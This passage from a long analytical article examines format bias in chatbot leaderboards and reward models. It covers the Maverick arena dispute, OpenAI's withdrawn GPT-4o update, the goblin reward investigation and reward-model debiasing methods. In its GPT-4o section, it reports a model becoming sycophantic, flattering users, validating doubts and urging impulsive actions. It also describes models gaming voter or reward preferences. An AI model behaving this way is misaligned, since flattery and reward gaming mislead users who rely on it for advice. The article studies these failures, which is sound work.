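The highest score may also be partly luck. If 27 variants were equally good and each measured score had a typical random error of 10 points, the highest-scoring variant would appear about 20 points better than it is. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* says that this advantage is small, around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that it disappears as new votes arrive. It rejects an estimate of more than 100 points because that figure came from a simulation in which the researchers chose the spread of scores arbitrarily.

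The operators' figure is plausible as an estimate of luck. If each variant receives 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, its score has a standard error of about 6 points, and the best of 50 equally good variants should score about 14 points too high. An example in the study is also consistent with this, since two entries of the same model scored 1069 and 1054, a gap well within their margins of error.

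However, new votes don't remove an advantage that comes from style. Suppose the 27 variants really differ in how much voters like them, again with a typical spread of 10 points. The best one will be about 20 points above the average variant, and more votes will only confirm its lead. LMArena argues that any non-trivial boost has to come from "substantial model improvements", and that helping developers find their best model is good. The argument holds only if voters' preferences are a good measure of quality. By the same reasoning, a variant that gained votes by praising every question would count as an improvement.

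The two sides also disagree about access. LMArena says any developer may test as many variants as the site has capacity for, that it published this policy in March 2024, and that it helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in early 2025. It also says it has always published results only for publicly available models. That is hard to reconcile with the Maverick case, where the leaderboard score belonged to a version the public couldn't download. Willison objected to an earlier version of the Arena's reply because it didn't address developers' ability to submit dozens of models and publish only the best score.

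Singh and colleagues recommend that the Arena permanently publish every variant's score and limit how many variants a company can test at once, for example to three. The Arena instead planned to mark a released model's score as provisional until the model collected 2,000 new votes, if its developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel. This would correct for lucky scores but not for voters' taste. Publishing every variant's score, especially alongside sample answers, would help more in studying format bias because researchers could see whether the chattier versions of the same model scored higher.

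Developers can also train models on the Arena's data. Singh and colleagues trained models with different amounts of it and tested them on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased the win rate from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replied that an AI judge, not people, decides the winner on ArenaHard. AI judges also have format preferences, so some of the gain could come from style. The experiment doesn't show how much the same training would help with human voters.

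None of this establishes that Meta chose the experimental Maverick for its emojis. We can't infer from the number of variants how they differed or why Meta preferred the one it announced.

### Emojis probably don't explain the gap

Goedecke's *Why are model arena leaderboards dominated by slop?* gives the popular interpretation. He writes that Meta seemed to have tuned the model to write very long, emoji-filled answers, that this worked, and that the drop from 2nd to 32nd suggests users may "genuinely prefer slop". The Arena's own regression supports the claim about length much better than the claim about emojis.

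The table converts the weights that Chen and colleagues estimated in April 2025 into leaderboard points. Each figure is roughly how many points a chatbot would gain if its answers were always one normalized unit ahead of its opponents' answers on that feature and otherwise equal to them.

| Feature | Weight | Points gained |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.2381 | 41 |
| Headers | 0.0290 | 5 |
| Very positive tone | 0.0285 | 5 |
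| Lists | 0.0201 | 3 |
| Bold text | 0.0135 | 2 |
| Emojis | −0.0039 | −1 |

On these weights, even a chatbot five units ahead on emojis would lose about 3 points. Length has almost four times the weight of headers, lists and bold text combined. The weights are averages over many chatbots, so Maverick's emojis could have been unusually popular, and the weight for tone may include some of their appeal. Still, the estimate doesn't support the idea that emojis alone explain the model's high ranking.

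Length and Markdown don't seem to explain the whole gap either. The Decoder reports that the experimental version fell only from 2nd to 5th, with 1307 points, when the Arena applied its ordinary style control. The 110-point drop from 1417 doesn't measure the effect of the style, because the adjustment also changes the other chatbots' scores. The 5th place is also not directly comparable with the released version's 32nd, which came from the unadjusted leaderboard. Style control might have raised the released version's rank if its answers were plainer than its opponents'.

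The adjusted rank also reflected the model's praise and persona, because style control removes only the effects of features that the regression measures. If a chatbot compliments the user in nearly every answer and voters like it, that appeal remains part of the chatbot's estimated strength. The experimental version also lost rank in the regression by Chen and colleagues. Tone is a likelier reason than emojis for any extra loss there, but their classifier measured how cheerful an answer was, not whether it flattered the user.

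The content of the answers may also have differed, since tuning a model for conversation can change which suggestions it makes and how well it follows instructions. Voters could have responded to those differences. The hosting problems that Al-Dahle described might explain some of the gap too, if they affected the released version when it joined the Arena less than a week after its launch.

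## GPT-4o's emoji and flattery updates in 2025, and what OpenAI changed afterwards

Meta never explained how it tuned the Arena version of Maverick. OpenAI has published much more about GPT-4o, ChatGPT's main model until August 2025. OpenAI announced more emojis in January 2025 and fewer in March, and in late April it withdrew an update that had made the model more flattering to users. It then published two accounts of what caused the flattery, but didn't mention emojis, lists or Markdown in either.

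### More emojis in January, fewer in March

By August 2024, OpenAI was already choosing versions of GPT-4o partly by what users liked. That month, it announced an update in its *Model Release Notes* that ChatGPT users "tend to prefer", according to its experiments and their feedback. OpenAI said it would like to explain exactly how the answers differed, but that measuring and communicating such changes was still a research problem.

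In the entry for 29 January 2025, under the heading "Increased emoji usage", OpenAI wrote that GPT-4o was now "a bit more enthusiastic" with emojis, perhaps especially when the user had typed some, and asked readers what they thought. OpenAI gave no reason or figures for the change. It may have intended the increase, or it may have noticed it only after training.

The January entry is missing from OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, a separate page about the whole product. In *Was anyone else's experience with GPT4o completely ruined after recent Update?* (2025), a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user who wrote fiction with ChatGPT complained about the update and said OpenAI had deleted the note. If so, OpenAI didn't hide the change for long, since the entry was on the model page in mid-2026 and Neowin's *OpenAI improves STEM answers in updated GPT-4o model and increases emoji use* had covered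 it. The product page also lacks entries for the launches of o3-mini and GPT-4.5 in the following month, so the gap may only reflect how OpenAI divided its news between the two pages.

On 27 March OpenAI announced the opposite change. It said early testers found the new version slightly more concise and less cluttered, with "fewer markdown hierarchies and emojis". "Markdown hierarchies" probably means nested headings and lists. OpenAI's post on Twitter listed "Fewer emojis" after three improvements in ability. Willison, who quotes the post, found it a frustrating way to announce what sounded like a significant upgrade.

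Willison also noted that the new version of GPT-4o had reached second place on the Arena, behind Gemini 2.5. Nine days later, Meta announced a score that would put Maverick in second place. Maverick's answers were full of emojis, while OpenAI had reduced them in GPT-4o. These results are consistent with the Arena's own regression that April, in which emojis had little effect on votes. They don't show that cutting emojis helped GPT-4o, because the same update also improved its coding and instruction following.

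### The update that OpenAI withdrew

The next update reached all users on 25 April. OpenAI said it improved problem-solving in science and mathematics, changed when the model saved memories, and made "subtle changes to the way it responds". According to Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025), OpenAI also claimed better "vibes" and formatting but shared no benchmarks. The claim doesn't show whether the model used more formatting or less.

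OpenAI says in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the second and longer of its post-mortems, that the update made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI considered this a safety problem as well as an unpleasant experience, because people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

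OpenAI started the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday, it had concluded from early usage and user feedback that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt late that night to limit the damage. On Monday it began returning everyone to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

### How the reward signals changed

OpenAI published its first post-mortem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April. It attributed the sycophancy to paying too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Willison called this post-mortem "relatively thin" and welcomed the second, published on 2 May, as much more in-depth.

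The second account describes reinforcement learning with several reward signals, such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. According to OpenAI, the choice of signals and their relative weights shape the trained model's behaviour.

The April update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI also says that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

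Invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose flattery lowers an answer's primary score by 0.5 and raises its thumbs-based score by 0.6. If the primary score has a weight of 80% and the thumbs-based score 20%, flattery lowers the total reward by 0.28. If the two have equal weight, flattery raises it by 0.05. Under the earlier drift-penalty formula with β = 0.1, the odds of a flattering answer would be divided by about 16 in the first case and multiplied by about 1.6 in the second, though only the weights differ. OpenAI has not published its weights or explained how it combines the signals, so the real effect could have been larger or smaller.

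A thumbs rating also contains less information than a preference pair. The user sees one answer and often rates it immediately, with no franker answer to compare it with. Someone who asks whether to quit a job and is told the plan is brilliant may press thumbs-up long before finding out whether it was. This fits the first post-mortem's point about short-term feedback. But the ratings are still useful, and OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

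OpenAI was less sure about the role of memory, the feature that carries details from one conversation to the next. It had seen cases in which memory made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence of a broad increase. It called its whole explanation an "early assessment". The post-mortem reports no training run without the thumbs signal, which would have been the most direct way to measure its effect.

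### Why the tests didn't stop the release

Before a release, OpenAI runs offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of prompts in areas such as mathematics, coding and personality. It also runs A/B tests, in which a small share of users get the new version and the company compares their reactions with everyone else's. OpenAI says the April update's offline results generally looked good and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. None of the evaluations required for deployment specifically tracked sycophancy.

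The A/B test also had a weakness because OpenAI's usual measures in these tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it had just trained the model partly on such ratings. If the model had learned to earn a thumbs-up by flattering people, the flattery would have counted as an improvement. OpenAI doesn't make this point, but it accepts that the test lacked the right signals to show sycophancy in enough detail. The same problem arises when AI judges both label the training data and rank the finished models.

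The best warning came from expert testers who talked to the model in sessions OpenAI calls "vibe checks". Some reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and OpenAI says some were more concerned about a change in the model's tone and style. The company had to weigh a few subjective doubts against good test results, and it released the update because the users who had tried it responded well. It later called this the wrong decision.

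OpenAI then promised to treat personality and similar problems as reasons to block a release, even when A/B results look good. It said it would add sycophancy tests to its deployment process and give more weight to hands-on testing, and that it might let volunteers try some versions early. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. It has not explained limitations consistently in its release notes. In June 2025, it listed limitations for updates to voice and search, including longer search answers, but its 2026 notes on GPT-5.5's formatting list none.

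### The flattery explanation doesn't cover the emojis

OpenAI announced GPT-4o's extra emojis three months before the update that introduced the thumbs-based reward, and the reduction in emojis one month before it. These dates don't support attributing the emojis to the thumbs ratings, although users who enjoy praise may also enjoy cheerful icons.

Earlier user feedback could still have influenced the January version. In the first post-mortem, OpenAI says it uses thumbs ratings to teach its models in general, whereas in the second it says it added a reward signal based on them in April. Both can be true if OpenAI had previously used the ratings in another way, for example to choose training examples. OpenAI doesn't say in either post-mortem what the ratings contributed to the January version.

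The testers' worries about "tone and style" are no better as evidence of a formatting change, because "style" could mean emojis and bullet points or, equally, the praise and eager manner that users complained about that weekend. The post-mortems therefore show that a change in reward signals can alter how a chatbot treats people within a single update, but not that the same change altered its formatting.

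### Formatting in the GPT-5 releases

GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default model on 7 August 2025. Users found it too reserved, and eight days later OpenAI made it warmer with small acknowledgements such as "Good question". OpenAI said its internal tests showed no increase in sycophancy, which it now defined as "excessive flattery that can feel insincere". In May, it had also counted encouraging anger and impulsive decisions as sycophancy. The narrower definition makes it harder to tell whether the tests covered those behaviours too.

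Later releases changed the formatting more directly. The table lists the relevant announcements from OpenAI.

| Date | Product | Announced change |
|---|---|---|
| 16 September 2025 | ChatGPT search | Answers formatted for quicker understanding |
| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Instant | More clearly structured explanations, with important information first |
| 30 January 2026 | ChatGPT | More visual answers that are easier to scan, with key people, places and ideas highlighted |
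| 5 May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant | Less "overformatting" and fewer gratuitous emojis |
| 28 May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant | Fewer overly long or bullet-heavy answers |
| 24 June 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant | Less templated formatting, with more restraint |
| 6 July 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant Mini | Fewer repetitive or overly structured answers |
| 7 October 2026 | GPT-6 | Automatic choice between plain text, visuals and interactive elements |

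Until January 2026, OpenAI presented more structure as an improvement. From May to July, it presented less structure as an improvement. It claimed that both changes made responses easier to read, which is possible if structure helps with some requests and hinders others. The December note was mainly about looking things up, step-by-step instructions and technical writing, where lists and headings are often useful. The 28 May note was about everyday conversation, but it also mentioned practical help, so the two notes overlap.

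ChatGPT's users also had different tastes. In its first post-mortem, when ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, OpenAI wrote that a single default "can't capture every preference". Caoui estimates that only about 53% of Arena users would prefer an answer with an emoji, so either default would disappoint about half of them. By the end of 2025, OpenAI had added settings for emojis, headers and lists.

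None of these notes gives a count of emojis, bullets or headers, and each compares a model only with its predecessor, so we can't add the changes together. GPT-5.5 Instant used fewer gratuitous emojis than GPT-5.3 Instant, the model it replaced, but it could have used more than GPT-4o did after March 2025. We know only that more than a year after announcing fewer emojis, OpenAI still saw enough of them in its default model to advertise another reduction.

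OpenAI says GPT-6 can answer with diagrams, side-by-side comparisons or working tools such as a bill splitter, and can keep to simple text when that works best. Format bias could therefore extend beyond Markdown, since a judge that favours visual answers could push a model towards an interactive chart where a sentence would do. The announcement doesn't explain how OpenAI trained the model to choose between formats.

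### A reward for one personality spread a taste for goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces its models' habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors to a particular reward. The habit involves wording rather than formatting, but the investigation is unusually detailed.

OpenAI first noticed the pattern after it launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025. Users had complained that the model was oddly familiar in conversation, so staff checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked them to include "goblin" in the check. Use of the word in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increase didn't seem alarming until GPT-5.4 produced a much larger one.

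This time the investigators found that mentions of goblins were concentrated among people who had chosen "Nerdy", an optional ChatGPT personality instructed to be playful and avoid self-seriousness. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

The instructions alone could have explained some of this, so OpenAI looked at the training rewards. It compared the scores of reinforcement learning answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins with the scores of answers to the same task that didn't. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality was higher for the creature answers in 76.2% of the datasets. OpenAI concludes that it had unknowingly given high rewards to metaphors with creatures.

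The audit compared whole answers, so the reward may have favored a playful style that often included goblins. To find out whether the word "goblin" itself raised the score, OpenAI would have to score pairs of answers that differ only in that word, such as the same joke with a goblin and with a badger.

OpenAI applied this reward only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but the model also began mentioning goblins more often without them. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both conditions, though they started at a lower rate without the instructions. OpenAI takes this as evidence that the habit transferred from the Nerdy training to the model's ordinary answers.

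Reinforcement learning made the model mention goblins more often, and OpenAI then used some of its output as examples to imitate in supervised fine-tuning, which could strengthen the habit. When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples with goblins and gremlins. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as verbal tics, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

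GPT-5.5 is the clearest sign that the goblin habit no longer depended on the Nerdy personality. OpenAI never offered Nerdy with that model, but goblins appeared more often in its answers than in GPT-5.4's, even excluding GPT-5.4's Nerdy answers. However, OpenAI reports no version trained without the Nerdy reward, so it can't say exactly how much of the spread that reward caused.

OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the investigators found the cause, so for that model the company added an instruction against goblins to Codex, its coding tool. Like the change to GPT-4o's system prompt, this limited the behaviour without retraining the model.

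Formatting could spread the same way. According to the second sycophancy post-mortem, OpenAI was already fine-tuning GPT-4o on answers from existing models, and a model that imitates such answers may learn their bullets and bold text along with their content. If training rewarded lists for one personality or task, they might appear in ordinary conversation too. This is a guess, because the goblin investigation didn't cover formatting.

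### What OpenAI's own account can show

Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) quotes a post that Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, published the day before OpenAI's explanation. He had seen the instruction about goblins and assumed that the model would otherwise mention them a lot. His guess about the behaviour was good, but only OpenAI could look up which reward had favoured it.

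The same access makes the sycophancy post-mortems valuable, because analysis of public chats could not have shown that OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, or that its testers had doubts before the release. OpenAI's admission that it overrode those doubts is also more believable than its usual claims of improvement, since it makes the company look worse.

But OpenAI chooses what to publish and when. On 17 March 2026, it announced the end of the Nerdy personality "to simplify options and improve response quality", without mentioning goblins. Six weeks later, it described the same decision under the heading "The end of the goblins". Both reasons may be true. Its accounts of GPT-4o also omit a description of the primary reward signal, the number of people in the A/B test, and any measurement of how sycophantic the model was before and after the update.

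Other researchers can't fill these gaps by repeating the training, because they have neither the data nor the reward models. They can test a finished model, but that gets harder with time. OpenAI released the March 2025 version to developers as "chatgpt-4o-latest", a name that covered successive versions, and it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. The goblin post is a partial exception, since it includes a command that starts Codex without the instruction against goblins, which lets users see how GPT-5.5 behaves without it.

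If OpenAI still has the training records for the January 2025 version, it could repeat the comparison it made for goblins, this time with emojis. It could compare answers to the same prompt, with and without emojis, to see which reward signals scored the emoji versions higher. That would show whether users' ratings, some other reward or none of them favoured emojis, which is unclear from its public statements.

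## Removing format bias from reward models

A developer who finds that a reward model favours bold text or lists can change its training data, change its training objective, or edit the finished model. Researchers have tried all three, and some corrected reward models now choose the formatted version of an answer only about half the time. A chatbot trained with a corrected reward model won't necessarily use less formatting, though. A correction can also go too far and remove a preference for lists that readers share.

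### Deleting the formatted answers

The simplest correction is to delete every preference pair in which an answer contains the unwanted format, so that the reward model never trains on a pair in which the formatted answer was preferred. Zhang and colleagues lost 57% of their UltraFeedback pairs when they did this for bold text and lists together.

The table compares the result with an uncorrected reward model and with the paper's own alternative, a reward model that scores quality and format separately. The bold and list columns show the formatted version's win rate on edited pairs, in percent. The other columns show accuracy on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model scores the better of two answers higher.

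| Reward model | Bold | Lists | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 89.0 | 92.5 | 98.3 | 71.4 | 83.1 | 85.1 |
| Deletion, both formats | 49.0 | 52.5 | 92.2 | 64.4 | 75.5 | 81.4 |
| Two scores, bold only | 53.5 | – | 81.5 | 60.9 | 70.7 | 77.6 |
| Two scores, bold only, reordered batches | 52.5 | – | 97.5 | 71.1 | 83.0 | 87.3 |
| Two scores, lists only | – | 55.0 | 92.7 | 67.9 | 76.3 | 84.8 |
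| Two scores, lists only, reordered batches | – | 54.0 | 97.5 | 71.3 | 83.0 | 88.6 |
| Two scores, both formats, reordered batches | 50.5 | 53.0 | 97.2 | 72.8 | 82.9 | 89.7 |

Deleting pairs made the reward model almost neutral on both formats, but its average accuracy over the four RewardBench categories fell from 84.5% to 78.4%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to the smaller dataset. The mix of questions also changed, because those that usually get a list, such as requests for recipes or instructions, must have lost most of their pairs. Training on a random 43% of the original pairs would show how much of the drop came from dataset size alone.

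The share of pairs lost to deletion depends on how common the format is. Only about 3% of UltraFeedback answers contain bold text, so deleting every pair with bold text would remove at most 6% of the pairs. Lists appear in about a third of the answers and account for nearly all of the loss. Deletion needs no new labels and no change to the training method, so it is a reasonable choice for a rare format. But if the training data contains no lists, the reward model can't learn from it when a list helps.

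### Separate scores for quality and format

Zhang and colleagues wanted to keep the formatted answers without learning to favour them. They adapted ODIN, a 2024 method for removing length bias, whose first author, Lichang Chen, also worked on the format study. The reward model has two heads, which are final layers that each turn the model's internal representation of an answer into a score. One head gives a quality score q and the other a format score f. During training, the Bradley-Terry formula uses their sum:

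P(A beats B) = σ(q(A) + f(A) − q(B) − f(B))

If raters chose some answers for their bold text, the model can account for those choices with f and leave q to measure the content. The formula alone doesn't make this happen, because only the sum affects the prediction and the model could put the whole formatting bonus into q. The researchers therefore added a penalty:

penalty = |correlation(q, count)| − correlation(f, count)

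The count is the number of bold words or list items in an answer. The penalty is lowest when the count has no correlation with q and a correlation of 1 with f. Training computes the penalty separately for the preferred and rejected answers in each batch, multiplies it by a small coefficient (0.2 for the results in the table) and adds it to the ordinary ranking loss. After training, the developer should discard f and score answers with q alone.

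In both their preprint and the published conference paper, Zhang and colleagues write the opposite, that they evaluated the model using only the format score, f. This is almost certainly a mistake. Training makes f rise with the amount of formatting, so f alone would favour the formatted version in nearly every edited pair, but the reported win rates are close to 50%.

With both formats corrected, the win rate fell from 89% to 50.5% for bold text and from 92.5% to 53% for lists. Average RewardBench accuracy was 85.7%, about a point higher than without the correction. Most of that gain came from the reasoning category. It could be chance, since there is only one figure for each setting.

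The RewardBench scores don't show whether the corrected model undervalues a good list, however. The researchers removed the test pairs in which only one answer had bold text or a list, because the labels on those pairs might themselves reflect format bias. This makes the benchmark a cleaner test of content, but it also removes the cases in which a list may have made an answer better.

The model could also reduce the penalty without losing its preference for lists. Each batch consists mostly of answers to different prompts, but only the score gaps between answers to the same prompt affect preferences. The model could therefore lower the correlation by giving low scores to all answers about recipes, where lists are common, while still preferring the list when it compares two answers to the same recipe prompt. The edited-pair results suggest that this wasn't the main effect, because each pair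 contains two versions of an answer to the same prompt, and the preference almost disappeared in those comparisons.

### Why rare formats make the penalty unstable

Without a further change, the two-headed model became neutral on bold text, but its average RewardBench accuracy fell sharply to 72.7%, lower than after deletion. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to the rarity of bold text, which makes the correlation unreliable.

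Suppose training computes the correlation over 16 answers at a time and 3% of answers contain bold text. About 61% of these groups will have no bold text, so the count is zero for every answer and the correlation is undefined. In another 30%, exactly one answer has bold text. The correlation then depends entirely on how that answer's quality score compares with the others. If its score is two standard deviations above the average, the correlation is 0.52, even if bold text had no effect on the score.

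The penalty then lowers the score of what may simply be a good answer. In the next group, the only answer with bold text may be a poor one, so the correlation is negative and the penalty raises its score. Over many batches, this makes good and bad answers harder to tell apart, which would explain why accuracy fell so far.

To solve this, the researchers reordered the data. They separated the pairs by whether the answers contained the format and skipped the penalty in any batch without formatted answers. Formatted answers then appear together, so each correlation is calculated from many of them and a single unusual answer has less influence. For bold text, reordering raised average accuracy from 72.7% to 84.7% and left the win rate about the same.

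The original method did less harm to lists than to bold text because lists are more common. Zhang and colleagues say they are about 20 times as common, but their counts for UltraFeedback give a ratio of about 11. Average accuracy was 80.4% without reordering and 85.1% with it.

The method needs a rule for counting each format. Such a rule is easy to write for asterisks and bullets but harder for a vague quality such as "templated structure". The method also requires training a new reward model, although the developer can reuse the original preference pairs.

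### Relationships that a correlation misses

A correlation measures only how well a straight line describes a relationship. For example, a reward model might give an answer 0 points if it has no bold phrases, 1 point if it has two, and 0 points if it has four. If the three kinds of answer are equally common, the correlation between score and the number of bold phrases is exactly zero, even though the model rewards a moderate amount of bold text.

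The information-theoretic method that Li and colleagues published in December 2025 addresses this by replacing the correlation with mutual information. For a score S and an amount of formatting F, this is:

I(S; F) = Σ p(s, f) log [p(s, f) / (p(s) p(f))]

The sum runs over all combinations of score and formatting, and p is how often each occurs. Mutual information is zero only if knowing how much formatting an answer has does not help predict its score. In the invented example it is 0.92 bits, because the number of bold phrases completely determines the score. Training is meant to increase the information the scores carry about raters' preferences and reduce the information they carry about an unwanted attribute, such as length, flattery or format.

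This method covers more kinds of bias than a correlation does, but the developer must still name the attribute and measure it. How much better it works for formatting is also unclear, because the comparison seems to rely on win rates from the earlier format study, and other changes in training could account for a difference of a few points.

Both penalties can also remove too much. Suppose answers with lists contain better advice, worth 1 point on average. A reward model that scored only the advice would give those answers higher scores, and both methods would detect a correlation between score and lists. Removing it would require the model to subtract about a point from every answer with a list, even though the list itself had not affected the score. The model's win rate for lists on edited pairs would then fall well below 50%. The two-headed model's win rate for lists was 53%, which shows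 no sign of this overcorrection, perhaps because the penalty's coefficient was too small to override the ranking loss.

### Training on pairs in which the structured answer loses

Bharadwaj and colleagues trained the reward model on counterexamples without changing its design. They began with pairs from Skywork's preference data in which neither answer had the feature they wanted to correct. GPT-4o rewrote the rejected answer to add that feature, and the original preferred answer was still labeled as better. For structure, this produces pairs in which a plain answer is preferred to a worse answer with a list.

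They made 750 such pairs for structure and added 250 examples based on Arena conversations to keep the mixture closer to ordinary data. They then trained existing reward models on this mixture for three passes using LoRA, which updates a small set of added weights and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. This takes much less compute than training a reward model from scratch, but it requires a language model that can add one feature without changing the content.

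These pairs give the largest correction when the two answers are close in content, which is where formatting does the most damage. If structure earns a bonus of 0.64, the figure implied by the original training data, a preferred answer that leads by 2 points on content still leads by 1.36 after the rewrite, and the loss pushes only weakly against the bonus. If the preferred answer leads by only 0.5, the bonus puts the worse answer ahead, and the loss pushes against the bonus about 2.6 times as strongly.

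Averaged over structure, length, jargon, flattery and vagueness, the reward models' disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. RewardBench scores hardly changed. The average hides a difference between the features:

| Feature | Change in disagreement with people, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Flattery | +3.8 |
| Structure | +4.7 |

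For structure alone, disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3%. The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from −5.4 to +14.9 points, so the rise could be due to chance, but there is no evidence that the method helped. Bharadwaj and colleagues call the rise overcorrection. Before training, the reward models picked the structured version in 89.5% of pairs, as often as people did. The training lowered their rate by 10 points.

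The correction lowered the figure from 89.5% to about 79.5%, which is progress by the 50% standard but introduces an error by the human-rate standard. Developers therefore need to choose a standard before they correct a reward model for structure.

The overcorrection is the injection experiment in reverse. The structured answer loses every added pair, so none of those pairs keeps the bonus for structure from falling below the level that matches people's preferences. The 250 ordinary examples apparently weren't enough to prevent this.

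The choice of pairs may have contributed. Neither original answer was structured, so many of the prompts probably suited prose. The reward model was trained on pairs where lists lost on those prompts, but not on pairs where lists won on prompts that called for them. A developer could add some pairs where prose wins and others where lists win, based on the researchers' label for whether the user asked for a list.

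The team also tried correcting length, jargon and vagueness together, but left out structure. Training a reward model on 500 counterexamples for each of the three features brought it closer to human preferences on all of them, and its RewardBench score fell by about 0.9%.

### Editing a reward model that already exists

The corrections that take the least work change how a finished reward model scores answers, without changing the training data. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (April 2026) adjusts the model's internal activity as it scores an answer to correct for several biases, including bold text. Because the stored weights stay the same, a developer can in principle adjust the correction or switch it off without retraining the model.

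Liu and colleagues instead make a permanent change to the last layer with BiasReducer, a method from September 2026. Most reward models convert an answer into a long list of numbers, h, and then calculate the score as a weighted sum:

r = w · h + b

The list w contains one weight for each number in h, and b is a constant. BiasReducer changes only w. It first trains a small network to detect seven attributes in h, including length, formatting, and the use of emojis and exclamation marks. The network learns to detect formatting from measured differences between ordinary answers and from rewrites that add or remove formatting.

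The method then calculates how each number in h varies with the detected attribute across ordinary answers. The result is a direction, C, and the edit removes some of the weight that lies along it:

w′ = w − λ × [(w · C) / (C · C)] × C

The strength λ controls the size of the edit. When λ = 1, the new score no longer rises or falls with the detected attribute on those answers, at least as measured by a correlation. A smaller λ removes part of the dependence, and a larger one turns a bonus into a penalty. (The published formula also adds a tiny constant to C · C to avoid division by zero.)

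For example, a reward model might have only two numbers in h, one for formatting and one for accuracy, with weights w = (3, 4). A heavily formatted answer with h = (2, 1) scores 10 and beats a plain but more accurate one with h = (0, 2), which scores 8. If the formatting direction is C = (1, 0), a full edit changes the weights to (0, 4). The formatted answer then scores 4, and the plain one still scores 8.

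In ordinary data, formatted answers may also be more accurate, so the formatting direction could include some accuracy, such as C = (1, 0.5). A full edit then gives weights of (−1, 2), which turns the formatting bonus into a penalty and halves the weight on accuracy, because the edit can't distinguish formatting from whatever usually comes with it.

BiasReducer limits this damage with a test on 13,172 ordinary preference pairs from Skywork. For each attribute, it tries 12 strengths from 0.125 to 2 and keeps the one that changes scores most without lowering accuracy on those pairs by more than two percentage points.

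For each new set of answers, the method ranks the attributes by how strongly the original scores vary with them and by how much each edit would change the scores. This requires no data on which answers people preferred. One version applies the top-ranked edit, and the other combines up to four edits. In the published examples for Skywork's small Qwen-based reward model, the combined version edited formatting at strength 0.5 on the hard part of *RM-Bench* and at full strength on Arena-StyleConflict.

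### Large gains on one-sided tests

The table shows average accuracy, in percent, over five reward models. RRM, an existing method that fine-tunes the reward model on extra preference pairs, was the stronger of the two training-based methods compared.

| Benchmark | Unedited | RRM | One edit | Up to four edits | Gain from up to four edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench hard | 52.5 | 56.8 | 58.7 | 60.8 | 8.3 |
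| Arena-StyleConflict | 32.8 | 37.6 | 48.5 | 50.8 | 18.0 |
| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0 | 71.6 | 73.0 | 73.9 | 6.9 |

These are substantial gains for a method that changes only one layer, but the edited models still do poorly when mistakes are hard to see. On hard general-knowledge comparisons, their accuracy rose from 26.1% to 44.8%, which is worse than guessing.

The two benchmarks with the larger gains contain only pairs in which the shorter or plainer answer should win, so an edit that pushed a reward model too far towards short, plain answers would look like an improvement. A program that always chose the shorter answer would score 100% on Arena-StyleConflict. Overcorrection would show up as a fall in accuracy on the easy *RM-Bench* comparisons, in which the correct answer is the more elaborate one, but Liu and colleagues don't report those results.

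In the reward model GRM-Llama3.1-8B, a single edit at full strength raised accuracy on the hard comparisons by 22.8 points. BiasReducer chose a lower strength, probably because the full edit did too much harm on ordinary pairs. The lower strength raised accuracy on the hard comparisons by only 9.2 points. On one-sided benchmarks, scores can keep rising as the edit gets stronger, even after it has started to damage the reward model.

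The two-point limit on ordinary pairs offers some protection, but it is weak for lists because it covers all the pairs together. An edit could cause many errors on the few prompts where a list helps and still stay within the limit.

Removing "formatting" also removes other features. The network's signal for each attribute had an average correlation of only 0.55 with the measured attribute on new data. A gain from the formatting edit therefore doesn't prove that formatting caused the original mistakes. Liu and colleagues also tried editing along the direction that their network uses to represent each attribute, instead of the direction that varies with it in ordinary answers. Average gains were then below one point on every benchmark. This could mean that the narrower direction had little to do with the reward, or that much of the benefit comes from changing features that accompany the named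 one.

### Do the corrected reward models produce plainer chatbots?

The best evidence suggests that deleting formatted answers from a reward model's training data may not stop DPO from increasing formatting. The baseline reward model in the injection experiment was trained on data without formatted answers, but DPO with it still increased both lists and bold text. Answers with lists may have scored higher because of their content rather than their format.

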